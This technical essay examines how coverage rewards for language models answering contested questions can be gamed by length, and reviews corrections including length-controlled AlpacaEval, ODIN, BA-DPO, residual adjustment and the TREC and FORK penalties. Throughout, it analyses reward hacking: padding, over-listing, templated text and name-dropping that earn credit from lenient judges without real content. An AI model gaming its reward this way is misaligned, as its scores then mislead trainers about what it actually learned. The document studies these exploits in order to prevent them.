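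| A view restated in other words | Rises | No change | No change, or rises by mistake |
| Filler | Rises | No change | No change, or rises by mistake |

With a perfect matcher, the formula rewards guessing at further views but neither rewards nor penalizes padding. The reward also stops rising once an answer covers every reference, whereas a learned preference for length has no such limit. A coverage reward with an accurate matcher is safer in this respect.

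The difference is less clear in practice. Some of the human preference for longer answers is reasonable, since they often contain more, so not all of what a reward model learns about length is an error. It is also hard to confirm that better data or another correction has removed a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Real matchers are also trained models, so a coverage reward can have learned errors as well as its built-in incentive.

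### When a language model judges coverage

The two problems overlap when a language model judges which views an answer contains. A longer answer has more chances to match a view, and it may also look more thorough, which could make the model more likely to credit it with views it doesn't contain.

A judge's preference for thoroughness affects one verdict when it compares two answers, but when it scores coverage, that preference can affect the verdict on every missing view. Suppose an answer lacks five of ten reference views, and the judge wrongly credits each missing one 5% of the time. The answer then gets credit, on average, for 0.25 views it doesn't contain. If a longer, better-organised version with the same content raises the error rate to 10%, the undeserved credit doubles to 0.5 views.

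Judges do make more errors in an answer's favour than against it. Before choosing judges for their medical and science experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidates with the majority verdict of their three evaluating models. All five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit:

| Judge | Undeserved credit, medicine | Credit withheld, medicine | Undeserved credit, science | Credit withheld, science |
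|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts. An untrained model's answers probably fail most criteria, which gives a judge more chances to give credit wrongly than to withhold it wrongly, so the accurate judges may not be lenient. That can't explain the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which in medicine wrongly gave credit about 37 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. The figures don't show whether length or layout caused any of the errors.

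A judge of coverage may be less biased than a judge of overall quality. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset where GPT-4 had rated separate qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness, before the ratings were combined. Asking whether an answer contains one particular view is narrower still. But Mahmoud and colleagues' judges were asked narrow questions and still credited answers with claims they didn't contain.

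A direct test would add a known bias to the judge and observe what the model learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that does this for rubric rewards in general. The same design could test a coverage reward by training once with an unbiased judge and once with a judge that favours lists.

### Would a general quality score restrain length?

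An obvious response is to add a score for overall quality, so that a bloated answer loses there what it gains in coverage:

Total reward = coverage + w × quality

Here w is the weight of the quality score. Extra text lowers the total only if w times the loss of quality exceeds the gain in coverage. If the quality score comes from a reward model that favours length, extra text raises both terms, and adding the quality score makes the problem worse.

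Even a slight preference for longer answers can matter, because GRPO rescales the differences between rewards. If four answers to the voting question tie on coverage, coverage doesn't favour any of them, but if the quality score rates the longest slightly higher, training will favour it. Such ties should be common on questions with few references, where coverage can take only a few values.

A quality score that penalises verbosity would counter the pressure toward longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' evaluating models preferred the untrained model, whose answers were shorter, when they judged without rubrics, so a score like theirs might well have restrained length in training. But those evaluators were explicitly instructed to consider conciseness and relevance, and a general preference score may not account for either. On contested questions, a score that penalises length too heavily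 could also lead a model to drop views, since that is the easiest way to shorten an answer. This could raise the total reward if quality had a high enough weight.

A quality score can also introduce biases unrelated to length. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They tested phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which express the writer's own doubt and don't report that people disagree, but a reward model that penalised both would favour answers that take one side.

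All this is inferred from separate experiments. Fu and colleagues' reward has no general quality term, so their results can't show how one would affect length. To find out, a trainer would have to compare a reward for coverage alone with rewards that add a quality score, using at least one score that favours length and one that penalises it.

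## How can padding be told from real coverage?

When a model's answers get longer and its coverage score rises, the model may have learned to include more views or only to write more sentences. Average length and average coverage don't show which happened, because real coverage takes words too. People who evaluate chat models have a similar problem with judges that favour long answers. They either estimate how the answers would compare at equal length or arrange for the answers to be equally long. Both methods can be used for coverage with some changes.

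### Longer answers can hold more

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* tested whether extra length adds content by comparing answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before alignment (the base model) and after. It used 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from sources such as Reddit. For each aligned answer, the researchers drew five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how fully the aligned answer covered the information in each base answer and, separately, how helpful each base answer was.

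When base-model answers included information that the aligned model's answers lacked, they tended to be unhelpful, so the aligned model had left out little of value. On the controversial questions, most base-model answers took one side, while the aligned model presented both sides much more often.

The researchers also measured coverage by dividing the number of words found in both answers by the number found in either. This score falls when two answers differ in length, even if the longer one contains everything in the shorter. A base answer with 30 different words, all of them among the 120 in the aligned answer, would score only 0.25. Very short answers are also likely to be unhelpful, which could produce the same pattern without any missing information. GPT-4's rating doesn't have this flaw, so it deserves more weight.

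Neither measure shows whether the aligned answer needed all its words, since filler would not lower GPT-4's coverage rating. Average lengths give a rough idea. On the open-ended questions, an aligned answer had 552 words and five base answers had about 745 in total, so the aligned answer was shorter than the material it drew together. On the controversial questions, an aligned answer had 412 words, more than twice the total of about 185 in five base answers.

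Some of that extra text was probably useful explanation, because GPT-4 rated the aligned answers much higher for depth. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were nearly as helpful at about a quarter of the length. They averaged 98 words and scored 4.37 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.78 for the aligned Llama model's. They scored lower for depth and higher for factuality.

### Shorter answers can cover more

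Length alone doesn't produce high coverage either. Fu and colleagues compared their trained models with systems that wrote much more:

| System | Average tokens | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 897 | 34.0 |
| Modular Pluralism | 784 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 327 | 46.7 |

Across the seven systems with both figures reported, length and coverage were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1, my calculation), whereas on the health questions the correlation was strongly positive.

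The trained model's token count leaves out its list of perspectives, so the full answer is probably around 650 tokens. Fu and colleagues do not say whether this coverage test scored the list, the summary or both. Even if it scored both, the trained model probably covered more than GPT-OSS-20B in less text, though by a smaller margin than the one in the table.

The prompts also differed. GPT-OSS-20B was told to consider historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. The references are values, rights and duties, so a paragraph on the history of an issue would follow the prompt but probably match none of them. The trained model's prompt asked only for a structured analysis and opinions, and training had already taught the model what kind of perspective to list. The order reverses on the adapted version of OvertonBench, where GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.421 and the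 trained model scores 0.359. Some of the 897 tokens may therefore have held reasonable views that were missing from the references.

A fall in length doesn't prove that coverage is honest. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a health model on rubrics, and its answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683, while Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers nearly tripled in length. *Health-SCORE* warns that shorter answers can still exploit a rubric, and recommends checking them for repetitive or templated text.

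### Estimating the result at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which the tested model and a baseline model each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

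They fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so 0 means 50%. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term reflects how hard each instruction is for the baseline and how much that matters for the tested model. The length term is:

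φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

Here φ is the strength of the length effect, estimated for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero, converting the remaining log-odds into probabilities and averaging over the instructions.

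Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 for one instruction and the length term is +0.9. The log-odds are then 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

The correction made the score much less sensitive to verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model for concise, ordinary or detailed answers, its plain win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison used 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. Arena voters can also favor longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

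A regression can wrongly attribute an answer's faults to its length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty on large values of the length coefficient, φ, lowered the estimate to 12.2%.

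Length-controlled win rates also remain somewhat sensitive to length in ordinary use. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. This could be leftover length bias, or the answers may have been better at some lengths.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid the estimate by giving the judge answers of similar length. In their test, called AdapAlpaca, the judge compares each tested answer with a reference answer in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote these reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000.

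One study explains a judge's preference by two properties of an answer. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information, which usually grows with length. In one experiment, three copies of GPT-4's answer pasted together had the same information mass as the original, and the judge preferred the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to originals with similar information mass. Asking for detail raised both information mass and the win rate, and asking for concision lowered both.

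A plain coverage score would rate the tripled answer the same as the original. The coverage score also differs from information mass because a digression on the history of ballot boxes contains information but no view.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three different instructions, in per cent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original references | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
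|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Be detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

They conclude that the length-controlled estimate is unreliable because it differs from people's choices in the first column by about 16 points on average. But those people saw answers of different lengths, while the estimate is meant to predict the result at equal length. The estimate differs from people's choices at matched length by about 6 points on average (own calculation). The matched judge is still closer, with a difference of about 1 point, but the comparison covers only three instructions to one model.

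Matching can also show how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, a method that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers about 45% longer. The model's win rate rose by 8.33 points on AlpacaEval and by 6.96 points with reference answers matched for length, so most of the gain remained.

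AdapAlpaca's length ranges are too wide for short answers. The good answer on compulsory voting has about 70 words and the padded one about 130, so AdapAlpaca would treat them as equally long. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that writing a reference to a set length may change its quality.

### Testing coverage at equal length

The simplest test is to give every model the same token budget and compare coverage within it. This needs no baseline or regression, because coverage is scored for each answer separately. The budget has to count all the text given to the matcher, including OP-GRPO's list if the matcher scores it.

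The padded answer wins without a budget, by 1.0 to 0.8, if the matcher is lenient enough to credit its last sentence. The table shows what happens when each answer may use only the whole sentences that fit. The good answer gains its honest fifth sentence, about easier voting, once there is room:

| Budget in words | Good answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
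| 115 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 135 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ranking reverses at 75 words, and the padded answer never does better than a tie. But cutting a finished answer can remove a view that the writer put near the end, so it is fairer to ask the model to write within each word limit.

Plotting coverage against the length limit gives a curve for each model. A second curve, used as a control, shows coverage for the model's shortest answers after they are lengthened with on-topic text that contains no views. Any rise in the control curve comes from false matches. If coverage rises no faster in the model's own longer answers, their extra length is probably padding.

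A third test is to delete sentences and score the answer again. In the padded answer, two sentences express the duty view, so deleting either one doesn't change coverage, but deleting both lowers it. The evaluator should therefore delete one sentence at a time, rescore, and stop when every further deletion would lower coverage. This can remove the opening sentence and the two restatements, about a quarter of the text, with coverage still at 1.0.

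The deletion test has two weaknesses. It keeps the vague sentence about turnout because the matcher wrongly credits it. It may also delete a reason as padding if the reason has its own sentence, such as "Staying away can be a protest". The test's result is therefore a reason to read the deleted text, but it would make a poor training reward.

Equal budgets also favour the exploits that save words. This table applies the 75-word budget to all five versions of the voting answer, again with a lenient matcher:

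| Version | Words used | Coverage | Views given with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About 70 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Padded | 59 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Over-listed | 55 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Templated | 41 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Name-dropping | 17 | 1.0 | 0 |

Controlling for length alone would rank the bare labels level with the best answers, even though they are only a quarter of the good answer's length. The last column needs a judge who doesn't see the reference list and who writes down each view in the answer, with its reason, and quotes the words that express it. A second step compares these notes with the references. Without the list, the judge has no listed views to read into a vague sentence, and having to quote the answer makes it harder to fill in what libertarians usually think. Mahmoud and colleagues' evaluators reached a different verdict once they no longer saw the rubric, but they rated overall quality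 instead of listing views.

### Does length control remove real coverage?

An answer needs more words to explain more views. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable route to a higher score, but for coverage that is only partly true. Suppose one answer explains two of five views in 36 words and another explains all five in 90. Both use 18 words per view, and neither contains padding. In a regression on such answers, each additional 18 words would add one view, or 0.2, to coverage. Removing that effect would erase the 0.6 gap between the two answers.

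*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had difficulty telling padding from real coverage in medical answers. The study asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers and measured how the score changed with length. The paper notes that these instructions change the content as well as the length, so the slope of score against length reflects both. The study applied this slope to ten models only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how far the results depend on an assumption.

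Scoring answers at several word budgets avoids much of the problem. At 18 words per view, a question with ten reference views needs at least 180 words. A model that knows all ten views and one that knows only five may tie at 90 words, but the first will score higher at 180. A single budget or adjusted score would hide that difference.

### Length adjustment in health benchmarks

Some rubric benchmarks now adjust for length. The original HealthBench formula, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, divides the points an answer earns by the maximum available and has no length term. HealthBench Professional, a later version, adds one. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

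adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and c is 0.0000294, so each extra 500 characters lowers the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions, the report uses a c of 0.0000784, which lowers the score by about 3.9 points per 500 characters. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points.

Adjusting for length reverses the ranking of two models on HealthBench Hard. Before adjustment, KMed-31B scored about 41.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 38.9 (own calculation from the adjusted scores and average answer lengths of about 4,100 and 1,700 characters). After adjustment, they scored 25.25 and 41.21. The adjustment doesn't show how much of KMed-31B's extra text was padding, because it lowers the score as much for a useful sentence as for an empty one of the same length.

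Very short answers can score poorly despite the adjustment. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, reports a mean score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000, and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The paper attributes the low score of the shortest answers to missing content that the rubric required. The questions may also have differed between these groups, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

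The same rates would do little to discourage guessing on a question with few references. The sentence about easier voting has about 110 characters and would lower the score by 0.3 points at the Professional rate, while matching one of five references would add 20. Adding a sentence would therefore raise the expected score whenever its chance of earning a new match was above about 1.6%, or about 4.3% at the higher rate. A benchmark for contested questions would need its own rate, chosen according to how many references each question has.

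## Can a reward model separate length from substance?

Length-controlled comparisons correct a score after training, when a model may already have learned to pad. Developers can also try to remove the effect of length from the reward itself, and ODIN and BA-DPO do this with some success for rewards learned from human preferences. A coverage reward comes from a matcher, so neither method fits it directly, and the nearest equivalent can penalise an answer for covering more views.

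### ODIN: one head for length, one for quality

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and a final layer, called a head, combines them into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave one reward model two heads that share the same features:

1. **Two scores.** A quality head produces the score r_Q and a length head produces the score r_L.
2. **Joint training on comparisons.** The sum r_Q + r_L has to predict which answer people preferred, using the same formula as an ordinary reward model.
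3. **Length loss.** Training also minimises |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1.
4. **Orthogonality loss.** A further term penalises overlap between the weights of the two heads, so that they draw on different features.
5. **Dropping the length head.** Reinforcement learning uses r_Q alone.

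The length head can explain the choices that people made because of length, so the quality head doesn't have to. Chen and colleagues trained both an ordinary reward model and ODIN on 22,065 human comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all comparisons | 70.1% | 69.2% |
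| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears with little loss of accuracy, but the last two rows show that a preference for length remains. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test comparisons. The quality head scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model (own calculation). ODIN measures the correlation across answers to many different prompts, so it can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher. This could happen if the head gives lower scores on prompts that call for long answers.

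GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a length bias among those answers matters even when the overall correlation between length and reward is small. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem with another correction, which estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the overall correlation on AlpacaEval's instructions fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than before the correction.

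Training with ODIN's quality head nevertheless produced better chat models. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with many settings and compared the best results at each average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, models trained with ODIN beat those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs also used length penalties and limits on the reward. Eight students who compared models of similar average length also preferred the ODIN versions, although they were instructed to value brevity. In one example, a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN model corrects the sum in 18 tokens, while a model trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty uses 69, including a statement that it was glad to help.

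Better data may not be enough to replace a second head. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, even though its training data contained no explicit preference for length.

### BA-DPO: estimating the bias during training

DPO has no separate reward model to split. Instead, an answer's implicit reward rises as the model becomes more likely to write it than the starting model was. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias term to the usual formula:

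P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θd))

Here d is 1 if A has at least 1.5 times as many words as B, −1 if B has at least 1.5 times as many as A, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates θ, the strength of people's preference for longer answers, while updating the model. The model then writes answers without θ, so any preference θ captured no longer affects them.

The bias term changes how much weight each comparison gets in training. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the reward model gives both answers the same reward. The comparison gets a weight of 0.5 if the answers are of similar length, 0.31 if the longer one won and 0.69 if the shorter one won (own calculation). A win for the longer answer gets less weight because the bias term already accounts for part of it.

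Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 people. In about 59% of the judgments, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the longer one won 73% of those. They trained a model with half a billion parameters and another with eight billion. The table includes R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty:

| | Tokens, 0.5B | Length gap, 0.5B | Judge's score, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Length gap, 8B | Judge's score, 8B |
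|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | −1.34 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | −0.66 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | −0.66 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | −0.74 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |

The length gap is the model's accuracy at predicting which answer people chose when the two answers differed in length, minus its accuracy when the lengths were similar. A positive gap suggests that the model has learned people's preference for length. BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added and brought the gap close to zero. R-DPO shortened answers more, but its negative gap suggests that it taught the models to prefer short answers.

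The effect on quality is less clear. The smaller model got the same score with BA-DPO as with DPO, while the larger one scored lower with BA-DPO. But the judge ranked the 8B models in order of answer length, so the lower score may only reflect the shorter answers. Ferrara and colleagues could remove the features behind other biases, such as Markdown formatting, from every answer before judging, but they had no way to do that for length.

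They also prove that votes alone can't show how much of a shared preference is bias. If everyone favours longer answers, the formula predicts exactly the same votes whether that preference is assigned to θ or to the real value of length. In their experiments the preference mostly went into θ, which had a much higher learning rate than the model and so adjusted faster. In a test with another kind of bias, raising the model's learning rate left more of the preference in the model. For contested questions, someone has to decide how much of the preference is bias, and a longer answer may well have won because it included another view.

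### Removing length from coverage scores

A matcher-based coverage reward has no heads to separate or votes to reinterpret, so ODIN and BA-DPO don't apply to it directly. Either could still help with a quality score that a trainer adds to the coverage reward.

For coverage itself, the nearest equivalent is to remove the part of the score that length predicts within each GRPO group. The program fits a straight line to the coverage and length of the sampled answers, then rewards each answer by its residual, the distance above or below the line. This is the idea behind length-controlled AlpacaEval, applied to training. Fu and colleagues did not try it with OP-GRPO, so the following example is only an illustration:

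| Tokens | Coverage | Coverage predicted from length | Residual | Advantage from coverage | Advantage from residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.02 | −1.41 | −0.45 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.06 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.78 | +0.02 | +1.41 | +0.45 |

The line rises by 0.12 for every 100 tokens. The 300-token answer now ranks first instead of the fullest answer. Ranking the 300-token answer above the 400-token one makes sense, since both cover the same share of views. But the 400-token answer also ranks below the 200-token one, although it covers more.

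With five references, the 500-token answer covers one more view than the 300-token answer. If its extra 200 tokens explain that view and give the reasons for it, the correction penalises what the reward was meant to encourage. The regression treats this case the same as padding that produced a false match, because the lengths and scores are the same in both. Since length is partly a cause of real coverage, a correction based only on length also removes some of the credit for that coverage.

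GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides the residuals by their standard deviation. Length accounts for 90% of the variation in coverage in this group, and the division scales the remaining 10% back up to full size. A residual of 0.06 therefore produces nearly as large an advantage as a coverage difference of 0.2 did before length was removed. If every answer used the same number of words per view, all the residuals would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the differences in coverage.

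A line through four points is also easy to distort. Adding a fifth answer to the group, a 20-token refusal that covers nothing, would make the line steeper. The 200-token answer's residual would rise from −0.02 to +0.05, and the fullest answer's would fall from +0.02 to −0.02, so training would discourage the best answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a related distortion in training on reasoning problems, where wrong answers lower the length that GRPO in effect compares correct answers against.

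The correction can even favour longer answers. If the shortest answer in a group has the highest coverage, the line slopes downwards and longer answers get extra credit. A trainer could prevent this by ignoring negative slopes, but the correction still wouldn't discourage padding that adds no coverage. When all the answers have the same coverage, the line is flat and every residual is zero. A fixed length penalty would favour the shorter answers in that group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a length term added with a fixed weight affects the advantage even when the main reward hardly differs between answers.

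### Pairs that change only length or format

A better correction would subtract only the credit that empty text earns. A trainer could estimate that credit by adding text that contains no views to finished answers and measuring how much coverage rises. If filler raises coverage by 0.02 per 100 tokens, correcting the four answers to a length of 200 tokens gives 0.40, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.74. The fullest answer stays first, and the 300-token answer still scores higher than the 400-token one.

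*CoLD* (2025) makes a similar correction to models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. It estimates how the score changes with length while correctness stays fixed, then subtracts that effect.

Ferrara and colleagues provide some evidence that such pairs measure a bias more accurately than ordinary comparisons do. In a separate experiment, they added signatures to the end of answers and simulated voters who favoured certain kinds of first names. The voters' average bias towards women's names was 1.00 on the scale of θ. The estimate was 0.95 from pairs that differed only in the name, but 0.71 from all comparisons between a woman's name and a man's, because many of those answers also differed in quality.

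For coverage, a trainer could use several kinds of pair to test a matcher or to train one:

| What stays fixed | What changes | What the coverage score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Views and reasons | Filler added | Stay the same |
| Views and reasons | Prose turned into a list | Stay the same |
| Views and reasons | One view split into two entries | Stay the same |
| Views and reasons | "Opponents say" becomes "some argue" | Stay the same |
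| Length and layout | Filler replaced by a missing view | Rise |

The last kind matters because a matcher that gave every answer the same score would pass all the other tests. To reward explanations as well, the trainer would need pairs in which filler replaces a reason, and the version with filler would have to score lower.

Good pairs are hard to make, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a reason or a new view, and a matcher trained on that pair would learn to ignore real content. If the shorter answer is always labeled the winner, the matcher may learn to prefer short answers, a reversed length bias that Fein and colleagues found in some newer reward models. Pairs also work better against some biases than others. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues used reduced the bias toward vague answers far more than the bias toward long ones.

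Length, item count and stock phrases probably each need their own correction. In the signature experiment, voters favoured both women's names and names common among Black Americans. When BA-DPO corrected only for gender, the model's preference for names common among Black Americans stayed as strong as with ordinary DPO, and its preference for women's names fell by only 28%. Correcting for both gender and race reduced the two preferences by 81% to 89%. On MultiPref, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, but the length-adjusted share that used Markdown formatting rose from 62% under DPO to 70%.

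A matcher can safely ignore stock phrases such as "some argue", but correcting for item count requires more caution. OP-GRPO matches entries to references one-to-one, so an answer needs at least as many entries as the references it covers. Subtracting everything that item count predicts from the reward would therefore remove credit for real coverage.

Adding these features to the within-group regression doesn't work for small groups. With four answers, a regression on length, item count and number of stock phrases has four coefficients, including the intercept. It can usually fit all four scores exactly, so the residuals are zero and there is nothing to train on. A trainer can avoid this problem by collecting pairs across many questions and estimating each effect separately.

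The estimates could still become outdated as the model changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a correction will work on the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. A model no longer rewarded for empty openings might learn filler that the original pairs don't contain, so the trainer would need to make new pairs from the model's latest answers.

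## Do penalties for length and unneeded content work?

On medical and science questions, a penalty works well if it targets content that an answer doesn't need. One such penalty, FORK, made a medical model's answers 2.6 times shorter than a plain coverage reward did, with slightly lower coverage. On contested questions, however, this kind of penalty could discourage a model from including real views that the reference list lacks.

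### A charge for every word

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed price for each word or token:

Reward = coverage − λ × length

Here λ sets the length penalty. Suppose it subtracts 0.1 per 100 words. Explaining a view in 18 words then subtracts 0.018 and adds 0.2 if the view matches one of five references, so including it still raises the score. Filler that matches nothing always lowers the score.

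A length penalty also applies to the words that explain a view. If a matcher accepts "Libertarians oppose fines" as a full match, the penalty gives the model an incentive to leave out their reason for opposing them.

### A free allowance, then a charge

A trainer can avoid much of this problem by exempting some text from the length penalty for each matched view. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees) describes an early version of this idea, from a pilot for TREC, a series of evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST then used the method for the definition questions in TREC 2003.

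Systems in the pilot answered 25 questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with fragments of text. Assessors listed the facts that a definition could contain and marked some as vital. They could check which facts a response included, but counting every concept in it proved unworkable, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision:

1. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contains.
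2. If the response fits within its allowance, precision is 1.
3. If it is longer, precision is the allowance divided by the length.

Only vital facts affect recall, but vital and optional facts both add to the length allowance. In the pilot's example, a response about Reeve contained two of three vital facts and one optional fact, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters.

The final score combines precision and recall:

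F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. The pilot used 5, and the 2004 track used 3.

An allowance of 100 characters would suit the voting question quite well. The sentence that says others would rather make voting easier, with its reason, has 91 characters without spaces. The table applies both penalties to the earlier answers, again with a lenient matcher (own calculation):

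| Version | Words | Coverage | Charge of 0.1 per 100 words | TREC allowance, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with the fifth view added | About 90 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Good | About 70 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Padded | About 130 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Over-listed | 55 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Templated | 41 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Name-dropping | 17 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The per-word penalty gives the highest score to the answer that only lists names. With the allowance, the full explanation only ties with that answer, which could also add about 370 characters of filler without penalty.

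The padded answer still narrowly beats the good one under the allowance. The matcher wrongly counts its vague sentence about turnout as a match, which raises its coverage and allows it another 100 characters without penalty. If the matcher rejected this sentence, the padded answer would score 0.72.

In the pilot, the scores ranked systems in almost the same order whichever assessor judged the facts, and the rankings broadly agreed with the assessors' overall preferences. But with β at 5, length had little effect on the scores. The top two systems averaged about 940 and 1,120 characters. When precision got more weight, a system averaging 165 characters ranked first.

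The scores were also noisy. In the 2004 overview, Voorhees reports that two systems' scores in the 2003 track had to differ by at least 0.1 on a 50-question test for the difference to be reliable. TREC compared finished systems, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on such a score would learn to pad its answers to fill the allowance.

### How FORK identifies unneeded content

A language model can now do what the TREC assessors found unworkable, which is to go through an answer piece by piece. FORK, the reward introduced in *Eat Your Precision*, uses such judgments in place of length:

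1. **Splitting.** A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence. It replaces pronouns where necessary and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. **Recall.** A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Recall is the weighted share of criteria met, just as in a plain coverage reward.
3. **Shared credit.** Each met criterion has one credit to give. The judge identifies every unit that helps to meet it, and those units share the credit equally. A unit can collect credit from several criteria.
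4. **Necessity.** The judge sets a threshold for the answer. A unit is needed if its total credit reaches that threshold.
5. **Correctness.** The judge separately checks the facts in each unit. One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect.
6. **Precision.** This is the number of units that are both needed and correct, divided by the number of all units.
7. **Reward.** The F formula above combines precision and recall, with β set to 1 or 1.25.

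Suppose one answer to the voting question has five sentences, all needed and correct, and covers four of the five views. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.8. Another has 20 sentences, of which eight are needed and correct, and covers all five views, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall 1. With β at 1:

First answer: 2 × 1 × 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

Second answer: 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 + 1) = 0.57

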